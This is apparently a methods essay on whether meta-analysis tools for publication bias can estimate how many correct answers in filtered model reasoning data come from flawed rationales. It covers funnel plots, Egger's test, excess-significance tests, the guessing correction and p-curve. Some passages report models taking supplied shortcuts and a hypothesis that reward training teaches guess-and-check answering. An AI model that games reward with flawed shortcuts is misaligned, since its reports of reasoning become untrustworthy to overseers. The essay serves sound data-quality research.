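Part of the gap comes from task difficulty. The model did better on both versions of tasks with few steps to edit, and differences in the number of these steps account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap. Pan and Pan present this figure as descriptive, not causal, and a different measure of the tasks accounts for only 26.6%. A more basic weakness of their test is that it compares right answers to two similar tasks, so a positive gap could mean that some tasks are easier than others, whatever role the written steps play.

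They also tried a simple mixture model, in which attempts that rely on the reasoning always succeed and the others succeed only if a shortcut is available. If s is the share that rely on the reasoning and g is the chance of a shortcut, the formula is the same as for the mixture of sound and flawed attempts. The gaps it predicted for the four language models were 6.4 to 11.7 times too large (47.7 points instead of 7.4 for GLM-5.3), and for one of them it required a negative probability.

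The mixture model assumes that an attempt with the desired property never gives a wrong answer, but the table shows that GLM-5.3 passed the changed version of 208 tasks whose original version it got wrong. The assumption is safer when the property is soundness, because a sound rationale should rarely fail the filter. But a lenient process check could still accept rationales that reach wrong answers. A developer can test for this by running the check on the rationales discarded for wrong answers. If it accepts many of them, either the check is too lenient or the reference answers are bad.

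The main experiment found no sign of shortcuts, so it doesn't show whether they pass an outcome filter, but smaller probes do. When prompts encouraged GLM-5.3 to use a supplied value, it took the shortcut in 5 of 50 tasks. The value was right in all five, so all five answers would pass. When told to rely on a supplied value that was wrong, deepseek-v4-pro did so in all 12 tasks, and the filter would discard all 12 answers.

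### Training changes the attempts

Standard selection models assume that journals choose among results without changing how researchers produce them. But researchers who know which results journals favor may *p-hack*, repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes "fast" p-hacking, such as running a whole experiment again, from "slow" p-hacking, such as trying different rules for excluding outliers.

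Rejection sampling resembles fast p-hacking, since the developer draws new attempts and keeps the successes. A selection model can handle this, because running many independent analyses and submitting only the significant ones is, as Andrews and Kasy point out, a special case of their model. STaR's rationalization step is closer to slow p-hacking because the model starts from the desired answer and writes reasoning that reaches it.

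In Cai and colleagues' theory, fast p-hacking always adds to the bias from selective publication, but slow p-hacking can reduce it when selection is strong. They estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias by as much as 54% in research on behavioral nudges and increased it by 27% in research on development aid. Slow p-hacking can reduce the bias because it produces results just past the significance threshold, which are smaller than many other published results. Right answers have no size, so there is no reason to expect rationalization to reduce bias in a similar way.

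Repeated training goes further than either kind of p-hacking, because the attempts that pass the filter in one round shape the attempts in the next. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* suggests that this may be why models guess an answer and then check it. Under RLVR, guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

The effect on g can be large. The example here again starts with 300 sound and 700 flawed attempts, with 175 of the flawed ones passing, and assumes that each new model reproduces the mix of reasoning in the previous kept set. If all flawed attempts have the same 25% chance of success, contamination falls quickly. If instead 70 of the 700 use a shortcut that works 90% of the time, while the other 630 succeed about 18% of the time, the overall g is still 25% in the first round, but the shortcut makes up a growing share of the flawed attempts.

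| Round | Contamination if all flawed attempts are alike | Contamination with the shortcut | g with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 4% | 15% | 71% |

By the third round, the model with the shortcut has a pass rate of 94%. A developer who carefully measured g in the first round and still used that value, 25%, would estimate a contamination rate of about 2%, when the true rate is 15%.

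## Can funnel plots and small-study tests reveal flawed rationales?

The oldest and most widely used tests for publication bias compare small studies with large ones. A single right answer has no precision, so these tests can't be applied to it, but a pass rate becomes more precise with more attempts. A developer could therefore treat each question as a study and its pass rate as the result.

### How the tests work

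A *funnel plot* shows each study as a dot, with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, smallest values at the top. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones scatter widely below, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If all the studies estimate the same effect and none are missing, the funnel should be roughly symmetrical.

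Selective publication can empty one of the funnel plot's bottom corners. A result is significant at the usual level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A large trial with a standard error of 0.1 needs an effect of about 0.2 to be significant, while a small trial with a standard error of 0.5 needs 0.98. If journals print only significant benefits, the small trials that readers see will report large effects.

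Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, measured this asymmetry with a regression:

estimate / SE = a + b × (1 / SE)

*Egger's test* fits a line to a graph of estimate/SE against 1/SE, where SE is the standard error. The slope b estimates the effect, and the intercept a measures asymmetry. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and two trials both estimate it exactly, a larger one with an SE of 0.1 and a smaller one with an SE of 0.5. Their points, (10, 5) and (2, 1), lie on a line through the origin, so a is 0. If the smaller trial's estimate had been 1.2, its point would be (2, 2.4) and a would be 1.75. The test checks whether a is further from zero than chance would explain.

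*Trim-and-fill* tries to correct the asymmetry as well as detect it. According to the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, an analyst first removes the small studies that make the plot lopsided and estimates the center from the rest. The analyst then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the center. This gives an adjusted effect and an estimate of how many studies are missing.

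Both methods assume that small and large studies would show the same average effect if none were missing. They also need standard errors that vary across studies and do not depend on the estimates.

### Their record in medicine and psychology

Egger and colleagues tried their test on eight meta-analyses, each paired with a large trial of the same treatment. Four of the meta-analyses had shown a clearly larger benefit than the large trial. The test indicated asymmetry in three of those four and in none of the others.

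But in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (2011), Sterne, Sutton and colleagues list several possible causes of asymmetry besides publication bias, including weaker methods in small trials, differences in patients or treatment, and chance. For example, small trials of magnesium after heart attacks suggested that it prevented deaths, but a very large trial showed no benefit. The funnel plot is plainly asymmetrical. Sterne and colleagues think publication bias can't fully explain the pattern, because many of the favorable small trials were published even though their results were not statistically significant. Poor methods in the small trials or improvements in standard care could also have contributed.

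Egger's test can also miss publication bias. In *Z-Curve Plot*, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) simulated 300 studies and deleted 118, about half of those with insignificant or negative results. This raised the average effect from 0.30 to 0.36, but Egger's test found no significant asymmetry (p = 0.21). They also reanalyzed 37 real trials that tested whether comparing people with others changes their behavior. Egger's test had found no significant asymmetry there either (p = 0.64), but models that allowed for publication bias predicted the data about 440 times better than models that ignored it.

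Small-study methods do better when selection is extreme and study sizes vary. The textbook chapter *Bias detection* simulates 100 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, 96 of them selected for being significant. The average published effect is 0.27. A relative of Egger's regression lowers the estimate to 0.02 by extending the regression line to a study with a standard error of zero. Trim-and-fill also indicates bias but barely lowers the estimate. *Funnel Plot with Trim and Fill*, from the documentation for the statistics package metafor, recommends the method only for checking how sensitive a result is to one kind of selection.

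### Pass rates produce asymmetry on their own

In reasoning data, the developer decides how many attempts each question gets, and many pipelines use the same number for every question. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for Indian engineering entrance exams, reports four attempts per question. When the number is the same, there are no small and large studies to compare, and Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry when standard errors are all similar.

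The standard errors of pass rates do still vary, but for a reason that undermines the test. Meta-analysts often convert a proportion to *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The standard error of the log odds is

SE = √(1/correct + 1/wrong)

This depends on the pass rate as well as the number of attempts. The table shows results for questions with 16 attempts each, on both the log-odds and ordinary scales.

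| Correct out of 16 | Log odds | SE of log odds | Pass rate | SE of pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.95 | 0.76 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | −1.10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.108 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.108 |
| 14 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.875 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 2.71 | 1.03 | 0.938 | 0.061 |

On the log-odds scale, a question with 14 correct answers in 16 attempts looks like a smaller study with a larger effect than a question with 8 in 16. Suppose there are 40 questions with 16 attempts each, and ten have 8 correct answers, ten have 12, ten have 14 and ten have 15. Suppose also that every correct answer rests on sound reasoning, so the kept set contains no flawed rationales. Egger's regression still gives an intercept of 5.3 with a standard error of 0.34, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of asymmetry.

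On the ordinary scale, the same 40 questions give an intercept of −5.6, because standard errors there shrink as pass rates approach 0 or 1. The apparent bias has changed direction even though the data are the same. A third option is the double arcsine scale, which Barker, Migliavaca and colleagues prefer for pooling proportions (*Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews*, 2021). On that scale, the standard error depends only on the number of attempts, which is the same for all 40 questions, so the standard errors don't vary and the test can't be run.

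Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues (2014) showed the same problem in funnel plots for proportions, such as death rates after surgery. When the true proportion was extreme, funnel plots on the log-odds scale were asymmetrical even though no studies were missing.

More data makes the false alarm more likely, and a reasoning data set can have hundreds of thousands of questions. Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues (2017), in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, studied another measure whose standard error depends on the size of the effect. They simulated sets of small studies with a large true effect and with none missing. Egger's test indicated asymmetry in 67% of sets of 30 studies and in every set of 300. In the sets of 300, trim-and-fill also added an average of about 62 supposedly missing studies.

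Both groups recommend replacing the standard error with a measure based on study size. In Zwetsloot and colleagues' simulations, this brought the false-alarm rate back to the expected 5%. But if every question has 16 attempts, this measure puts all the dots on one horizontal line.

### When the number of attempts varies

Some developers vary the number of attempts per question, but they usually give more to harder questions. *DART-Math* (2024) describes sampling answers to each question until a set number are correct, up to a limit. Collecting four correct answers takes about 5 attempts at a pass rate of 80% and about 40 at 10%.

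*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples in stages, for example making 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 at those still unsolved, then 100 at those unsolved after that. A problem solved in the first stage must have an observed pass rate of 50% or 100%, while one solved in the last stage can have a pass rate of 1%. The smallest samples therefore show the highest pass rates. Egger's test is designed to detect this pattern, but here the sampling plan causes it.

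To avoid this, a developer could assign each question a random number of attempts and plot pass rates against that number. The plot could reveal a real form of selection, because questions with no correct attempts drop out of the kept set. Suppose the model's true pass rate is 10% on every question, and half the questions get 4 attempts and half get 16.

| Attempts per question | Questions with no correct answer | Average pass rate on the remaining questions |
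|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 29% |
| 16 | 19% | 12% |

The questions with fewer attempts now appear much easier, and a small-study test could detect the difference. But the difference would reflect missing questions, which the developer can count. *Aryabhata*, for example, excluded from fine-tuning 31,470 questions that had no correct answer in four attempts. Trim-and-fill would estimate that number by adding imputed questions to the data.

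Other rules for dropping questions also change the funnel plot's shape. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which describes training for web-searching agents, keeps only questions with at least one success and at least one failure in four attempts. This removes both the easiest and the hardest questions. A developer would need to know all such rules to interpret a funnel plot, and would then have little need for it.

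### Why flawed rationales don't change the plot's shape

Publication bias distorts small trials more than large ones because a small trial needs a bigger effect to reach significance. An outcome filter applies the same condition to every attempt, whether the question gets 4 attempts or 400, so it has no such link to sample size.

In the earlier example, a pass rate of 47.5% was compatible with any contamination rate from zero to 100%. The spread of observed pass rates around 47.5% would be the same in every case, and so would the funnel plot.

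So even if sample sizes were randomly assigned and no questions were dropped, a symmetrical plot would not show that the rationales are sound, and an asymmetrical one would need some other explanation. Differences between questions would make the plot even harder to interpret. Schimmack (2026) notes in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* that small-study tests can have low power and too many false alarms when true effects vary between studies. Pass rates can vary too, from near 0 to near 100% on a mixed set of questions.

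### Using regression after an audit

Regression becomes useful once someone has checked the reasoning in a sample of the kept rationales. Meta-analysts use *meta-regression* to see how results vary with features of the studies, such as their size. Here the result would be whether a checked rationale is flawed, and the feature would be the question's pass rate:

log odds of a flaw = α + β × pass rate

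A negative β means that flaws are more common on questions the model rarely gets right, as expected if contamination rises with difficulty. The audit detects the flaws, and the regression only describes where those flaws are concentrated.

A simple version divides the questions into groups by pass rate. In this invented example, reviewers check 100 rationales from each of three groups in a kept set of 100,000.

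| Pass rate | Rationales in kept set | Flawed among 100 checked | Estimated flawed rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 10,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 25% to 75% | 30,000 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Above 75% | 60,000 | 5 | 3,000 |

The estimated contamination rate is 13%. Pooling the 300 checked rationales would give 22%, because the audit oversampled hard questions. The hardest group has 10% of the rationales but about 31% of the flawed ones, so it is a sensible place for further checks. Discarding the whole group would be wasteful, because it would remove 6,000 sound rationales along with 4,000 flawed ones and lower the contamination rate only to 10%.

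A faulty shortcut that often gives the correct answer can make a question look easy, so some questions in the easiest group may have high flaw rates even if the group's overall rate is low. If such shortcuts are common, β could be close to zero or positive.

Adding other features, such as the variety of wrong answers, might help to find these questions, since attempts that share a faulty method may fail in the same way. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a wider range of wrong answers on problems with higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.55. Variety therefore partly reflects difficulty, and a regression should include both. Only an audit could show whether variety predicts flaws behind correct answers.

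The regression should use pass rates from fresh attempts. A question with a true pass rate of 10% and four original attempts is kept only if at least one succeeded, so its recorded pass rate is at least 25%. Using the recorded rates would place many hard questions among easier ones and blur the difference in flaw rates between them.

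## Can tests for too many successes reveal flawed rationales?

A set of studies can also look suspicious because too many of them succeeded. If ten experiments each had a 50% chance of reaching significance and all ten did, some failures are probably missing. This test doesn't need studies of different sizes, so it works even when every question gets the same number of attempts. On data filtered by correct answers, it can only detect the filter, because the wrong answers have all been removed. But if a developer adds the failures back, similar logic gives an estimate of how many correct answers came from flawed attempts.

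### The test of excess significance

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, compare O, the number of significant studies, with E, the number that one should expect. A study's *power* is its chance of a significant result if the true effect has a given size, and E is the sum of the studies' powers. For n studies, the test statistic is

A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E)

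If nothing is missing, chance pushes A above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

*Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* describes a set of experiments on whether reminders of money change people's behavior. The studies' average power was only 55%, but 86% of the results were significant. In a set of 20 studies with that power, E would be 11. If 17 were significant, A would be 36/11 + 36/9, or about 7.3, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

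The test doesn't identify the cause of an excess of successes. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* lists several practices that could produce one, including suppressing null findings, dropping participants and rerunning experiments. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses of clinical trials. They call the test exploratory and suggest applying it across many related meta-analyses, because a single meta-analysis often has too few studies.

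A more serious weakness is that power depends on the true effect, which analysts usually estimate from the same published studies. Schimmack points out that publication bias inflates this estimate and therefore E, which hides the excess. Suppose 20 trials have a standard error of 0.2 and the true effect is 0.3. Each trial has about 32% power, so E is 6.5. If selective publication raises the average estimate to 0.45, the calculated power rises to 61% and E to 12.3. With 16 significant trials, A falls from about 21 to 2.9, and the test no longer detects the excess.

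The original test also treats all studies as if they had the same true effect. Stanley, Doucouliagos, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance*, let the effects vary. If the true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ, a study's expected power is

Φ((μ − 1.96 × SE) / √(SE² + τ²))

where SE is its standard error and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With μ = 0.1 and SE = 0.2, expected power is 7% if all effects are equal, but 21% if τ is 0.3. The original test could mistake that difference for publication bias. A companion test asks whether the excess is larger than 5% of the studies, according to the documentation for the software function *esb.test*.

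In simulations by Stanley and colleagues, the new tests often outperformed Egger's test and a simple selection model. *Power Failure* (2026), a Replication Index blog post by the developer of a rival test, is much less favorable. In its simulation, the 2021 test of proportions detected bias 95% of the time when 90% of nonsignificant results were missing, but only 30% of the time when 80% were missing. The rival test still detected bias 98% of the time. Both versions of the excess-significance test also rely on an average effect that selection may have inflated.

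### Why the test is empty on a kept set

In a kept set of n rationales, O equals n. If a developer estimates the pass rate from the kept set itself, filtering inflates the estimate to 100%, so E also equals n and the test finds no excess.

Using a pass rate from the full sample avoids this but doesn't help much. Suppose the model answered correctly in 700 of 1,000 attempts, a pass rate of 70%. A random set of 700 attempts should contain about 490 correct answers, but the kept set contains 700. A is then 210²/490 + 210²/210, or 300, which is overwhelming evidence of selection. It would be 300 whether the kept rationales were all sound or all flawed. Replication Index notes that no statistical test is needed to see bias when a literature reports only significant results. At most, outsiders could use the test to detect undocumented filtering in a data set.

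A selection model doesn't avoid this problem. *3PSM and TES*, a draft manuscript on the two methods, shows that the difference between E and O is the slope of the selection model's log likelihood at the point of no selection, so both methods start from the same discrepancy. It also notes that the model's usual estimates fail to converge when every study is significant. This corresponds to a kept set, where every answer is correct.

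### The correction for guessing

Once the failures are back in the sample, a developer can estimate how many correct answers flawed reasoning alone would produce. If all 1,000 attempts were flawed and each had a 25% chance of success, E would be 250. The model got 700 right, so flawed reasoning can't explain all of them.

To estimate how many it does explain, let F be the number of flawed attempts and W the number of wrong answers. On average, gF of the flawed attempts succeed and (1 − g)F fail. If sound attempts never fail, then every wrong answer comes from a flawed attempt:

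W = (1 − g)F, so F = W / (1 − g)

correct answers from flawed attempts = gF = Wg / (1 − g)

With 300 wrong answers and g = 0.25, the formula gives 400 flawed attempts, of which 100 reached the correct answer. The other 600 correct answers came from sound reasoning. The formula is an old correction for guessing on multiple-choice exams. With five options, g is 1/5 and g/(1 − g) is 1/4, which is why the SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

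The table applies the formula to 700 correct and 300 wrong answers.

| g | Correct answers from flawed attempts | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.35 | 162 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 100% |

The estimate depends far more on g than on luck. If g is exactly 0.25, random variation in the number of lucky successes gives the estimate of 100 a standard error of about 12. Raising g to 0.35 adds 62 to the estimate. More attempts won't reduce the uncertainty about g, because the record of right and wrong answers can't determine it.

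The formula assumes that sound attempts never fail. If 60 of the 300 answers marked wrong came from sound attempts, because the checker misread them or the reference answer was wrong, only 240 failures would be evidence of flawed reasoning. With g = 0.25, the estimate should be 80, not 100.

The formula also requires the average of g over all flawed attempts, which is easy to get wrong when g varies. Suppose a model makes 100 flawed attempts at questions where g is 2% and 100 at questions where it is 60%. It gets 62 correct answers and 138 wrong ones. The true average of g is 31%, which gives the correct estimate of 62 flawed rationales. But 98 of the 138 failures come from the questions where g is 2%, so a developer who averaged g over the failures would get about 19% and estimate only 32 flawed rationales. A shortcut that always works is even easier to miss because it leaves no failures.

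Even with a perfect value of g, the correction would show only that 100 of the 700 rationales should be removed, not which ones.

### Comparison with hand counts

The Date Understanding data from Ho and colleagues allow a direct check of the correction. InstructGPT gave 88 wrong answers, and random guessing succeeds 17% of the time, so the correction predicts 88 × 0.17/0.83, or about 18, flawed rationales among the 170 correct answers (11%). The hand count was 47 (28%).

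Chance can't explain the gap, since the predicted 18 would typically vary by only about 5. The readers also rejected rationales with misleading irrelevant steps, so they may have counted some harmless slips as flaws, but 29 of the 47 would have to be harmless for the prediction to hold. More likely, g was well above 17%, because flawed reasoning can still rule out some of the options or contain a mistake that doesn't change the date.

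Ho and colleagues compare the 28% of correct answers that had flawed rationales with the 17% chance that a guess succeeds, but these percentages measure different things. Guessing alone would produce flawed rationales for 11% of correct answers, so it explains even less of what they found than their comparison suggests.

The correction comes closer on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no. The Llama-2 model that Kawabata and Sugawara tested was right in 59% of its attempts. With g = 0.5, the correction predicts that about 70% of those correct answers had flawed rationales, compared with the 81% that GPT-4 found. It may do better there because a model can hardly improve on a coin flip by eliminating options.

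Ho and colleagues used six tasks with a fixed set of options. The next table shows the correction applied to InstructGPT's answers on all six, with g set to the success rate of random guessing.

| Task | Guessing rate | Accuracy on training questions | Predicted flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Date Understanding | 17% | 66% | 11% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 60% | 17% |
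| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 33% | 54% | 42% |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 20% | 30% | 59% |
| StrategyQA | 50% | 53% | 87% |

Only Date Understanding has a hand count, but other details make the two highest predictions, for AQuA and StrategyQA, plausible. On AQuA, 56% of the rationales hit a 128-token limit before finishing, so many correct answers probably followed incomplete reasoning. On StrategyQA, the researchers observed that models usually retrieved relevant facts but could not work out an answer from them.

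### Guessing the most common answers

Math problems with open answers lack the natural guessing rate that multiple-choice questions have. The closest existing method for that case comes from Yona and colleagues, who wanted to know how much of the benefit of repeated sampling was guesswork. Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt but 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

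Their baseline ignores the problem. It counts the answers in MATH's training set and guesses the most common ones in order, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5. Its coverage after k guesses is the share of test problems whose correct answer is among the k most common training answers. They compared this with the coverage of 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Pythia families on 128 test problems, using 1,000 attempts per problem. They then calculated

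normalized coverage = (model's coverage − baseline's coverage) / (1 − baseline's coverage)

A score of 1 means that the model solved every problem, and a score below 0 means that it solved fewer than the baseline. The score has the same form as the correction for guessing, which estimates the share of sound attempts as (P − g)/(1 − g), where P is the pass rate. In the score, the baseline's coverage takes the place of g.

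All the Pythia models scored below 0. Llama-3-70B did much better, but many of the problems it solved could also be solved by guessing. The table shows its coverage with 1,000 answers per problem under three strategies.

| Strategy | Coverage | Normalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts by the model | 97% | 0.89 |
| 10 attempts by the model, then the 990 most common answers | 91% | 0.67 |
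| The 1,000 most common answers | 73% | 0 |

Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The 6-point gap between the first two strategies is some reason to doubt this. The gap is about eight problems, which means the model's further attempts solved roughly two-thirds of the problems that the mixed strategy missed.

The 73% is more worrying for someone building a training set. If a developer samples 1,000 attempts per problem and keeps every correct one, guessing without reading the problem could get nearly three-quarters of MATH problems into the kept set. For the first 100 guesses, guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on worked about as well as guessing the common answers.

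However, coverage is a poor measure of the contamination rate. A problem counts once whether the model solved it soundly 900 times or reached the answer by luck once. The baseline never repeats a guess, whereas a model often repeats its answers. A model that reasons soundly on some problems and repeats the same wrong answer on the rest could score below the baseline even though its correct answers are mostly sound. The team read correct solutions only from Pythia-12B, not from any model above the baseline, so it isn't clear how well the score predicts flawed reasoning.

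The baseline also needs a limited set of likely answers. The researchers tried it on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions that the models answered without rationales. With enough guesses, it beat all four models, partly because some kinds of question have few possible answers. One kind had 52 different answers in the training data, while another had 9,608. The baseline doesn't apply directly to long or free-form answers.

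### Other ways to estimate g

The baseline's coverage after 1,000 guesses doesn't measure the chance that a single flawed attempt succeeds. A developer could estimate that chance for blind guessing by checking how often the model gives a problem's correct answer to unrelated problems. Suppose the correct answer is 2, the model answers "2" in 1% of its attempts at other problems, and 10 of its 1,000 attempts at this problem are correct. With g = 0.01, the correction predicts 990 × 0.01/0.99 = 10 lucky successes, so blind guessing could explain every correct answer. If the answer were 468 and the model almost never wrote 468 elsewhere, blind guessing would explain almost none of them. But this method misses guesses informed by the problem, such as the multiples of 13 that Mang and colleagues' model listed for a problem about a circle of radius 13.

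Asking the model to answer without reasoning would capture such guesses, along with recall. Mang and colleagues did this in their probe, with 64 candidate answers per problem. To estimate g, the developer would need the success rate of a single answer, and even that can be much higher or lower than g.

Ho and colleagues trained versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to answer with and without rationales. On CommonsenseQA, the version without rationales scored 76% and the version with them scored 57%. If g were 76%, the correction would attribute more correct answers to flawed reasoning than the version with rationales gave in total. The direct answers probably reflect real knowledge of everyday life rather than guessing. On Date Understanding, the version without rationales scored only 14%, below chance, while InstructGPT's flawed rationales led to correct answers about 35% of the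 time. These figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but the accuracy of direct answers can't measure luck that arises during reasoning, such as two counting errors that cancel out.

Changing the numbers in a question can reveal whether a correct answer came from memory or coincidence. Adding up a rectangle's sides gives the correct area for a 3-by-6 rectangle, but for a 4-by-7 one it gives 22 instead of 28. If accuracy falls when the numbers change, some of the original correct answers probably did come from memory or coincidence, although the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. A developer could reduce that problem by using several new versions of similar difficulty.

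This method misses flawed reasoning that gives the correct answer whatever the numbers are. A model that assumes a triangle is equilateral without justification will keep getting the correct answer if the equilateral case always gives the maximum. A model may also have learned a procedure for one type of question but not when it applies. Ho and colleagues tested for something like this by holding out whole question templates instead of individual questions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 34% to 21% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 60% to 49% on Date Understanding. Changing only the numbers in a familiar template would not have revealed this dependence on templates. The drop doesn't mean that the reasoning was flawed, since a sound method can also be hard to transfer to an unfamiliar question.

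The most direct way to estimate g is to have people read a random sample of all attempts, including failures, and calculate how often the flawed ones succeeded. This also gives the sample's contamination rate, so the correction is useful only for other attempts. For example, a developer could apply the 35% from Date Understanding to a new batch of date questions that the same model got right 80% of the time. The developer would then estimate that 13% of the correct answers had flawed rationales, assuming flawed attempts succeeded as often on the new questions as on the old ones.

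## Can p-curve, z-curve and threshold tests reveal flawed rationales?

Counting successes reveals little when every result is a success, so some newer methods use only the significant results and look at how strong they are. P-values of 0.001 and 0.049 are both significant, but real effects produce far more p-values near 0.001 than near 0.049. These methods can't be applied directly to a kept set, even though it also contains only successes, because a correct answer has no strength to measure. A developer would first have to turn several attempts at the same question into a p-value for whether the model did better than guessing. Even a low p-value would not show that the reasoning was sound, because a model can beat guessing with flawed reasoning.

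### P-curve

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) proposed plotting the significant p-values from a set of studies. If a drug does nothing, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The curve is then flat, with as many p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. If the drug works, small p-values are more common. In studies with 46% power, about six p-values fall below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05. With 79% power, the ratio is about 18 to one. Leaving out nonsignificant studies doesn't change the curve's shape, because the curve includes only significant p-values.

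P-hacking can tilt the curve the other way. Researchers who keep adjusting an analysis tend to stop once the p-value drops below 0.05, so their p-values cluster just under that threshold.

The original test divides each significant p-value by 0.05. If no effect exists, the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test then combines them:

X² = −2 × Σ ln(p / 0.05)

For k studies, the analyst compares X² with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. P-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 give an X² of 14.7, which chance would exceed only about 2% of the time. Simonsohn and colleagues would say this set has "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone can't explain it. If the test finds no such evidence, a second test checks whether the curve is flatter than the one that studies with 33% power would produce.

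The researchers tried the method on two sets of 20 psychology studies. Studies in the first set reported experimental results only with an adjustment for another variable, which the researchers suspected was a sign of p-hacking. Their p-values leaned toward 0.05. The second set had no obvious signs of p-hacking, and its p-values leaned toward zero.

A p-curve concentrated near zero doesn't show that the studies' explanation is right. In an example from Simonsohn and colleagues, researchers test whether eggs improve health by telling one group to eat eggs and also to exercise more. The group's health may improve and the p-values may be tiny, even if the eggs did nothing. The same problem arises when a model reaches correct answers by some means other than its written reasoning.

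### The dispute over p-curve

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using the p-curve tests in their current form. Most of their criticism concerns a 2015 revision, which combines the p-values differently to limit the influence of any one very strong study. The revised test is highly sensitive to results near the cutoff. Three studies with z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 give an overall p-value of 0.048. Rounding the last z-score to 1.96 raises the overall p-value to 0.198.

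The revision also added a second curve, limited to p-values below 0.025. As a result, making one study stronger can turn a significant overall result into a nonsignificant one. P-curve's estimate of average power can also be wrong no matter how many studies it uses. In one example, the estimate settles at 87% when the true average power is 66%.

Morey and Davis-Stober also object that users often treat a significant p-curve result as an endorsement of the whole set of studies, when strictly it shows only that at least one study in the set has a real effect. In the 186 papers they reviewed, 84% of the p-curves showed evidential value.

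Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that the statistical problems exist but argues that they seldom matter. He considers the critics' examples unrealistically extreme. In his simulations of about ten significant studies, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened the overall result in at most 2.8% of cases. Adding a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the test's power by no more than 5 percentage points, and a study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to 0.05. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme p-values.

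He defends the 2015 revision as a deliberate choice. An error, fraud or a confounded experiment may produce one extremely small p-value, so he prefers a test that gives more weight to several moderately strong results. He says that earlier simulations by p-curve's developers had already included a case where the power estimate was biased, and he attributes the bias to a few studies with extremely high power.

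Simonsohn's simulations make a reasonable case for ordinary sets of psychology studies, though each simulation gave all its studies the same power. Reasoning data would be much more likely to cause problems, because a mixed set of questions usually includes many that the model almost always gets right, which are equivalent to studies with extremely high power. P-values near the cutoff could also be common. For example, with 18 attempts at each yes-or-no question, every question with 13 correct answers would have a p-value of 0.048.

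### Z-curve and the limit on false discoveries

Z-curve also uses only significant results, but it estimates how many tests researchers must have run to produce them. The z-scores of studies with the same power follow a bell curve around a common mean. *Z-curve 2.0* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2022) fits a mixture of seven such curves, centered at the whole numbers from 0 to 6, to the z-scores above 1.96. The first four correspond to power of 5%, 17%, 50% and 85%, and the rest to nearly 100%.

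The weights of these curves give the *expected discovery rate* (EDR), the share of all tests, published or not, that should have been significant. Suppose the fit assigns 90 of 100 significant results to the curve with 50% power and 10 to the curve with 5% power. It would take about 180 tests to produce the 90 and about 200 to produce the 10, so the EDR is 100/380, or 26%. If 80% of the published results are significant, many nonsignificant ones are probably missing.

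The EDR also limits how many of the significant results can be false. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, use a formula from the statistician Branko Sorić:

maximum false discovery rate = (1/EDR − 1) × α/(1 − α)

Here α is the significance level, usually 0.05. With an EDR of 0.3, the maximum is 12%. The formula assumes that tests of real effects always give significant results, so every nonsignificant result comes from a test of an effect that doesn't exist. This assumption maximizes the number of tests of nonexistent effects, and therefore the number of false discoveries. For clinical trials in leading medical journals, Schimmack and Bartoš estimated an EDR of 30% and a maximum false discovery rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 21%.

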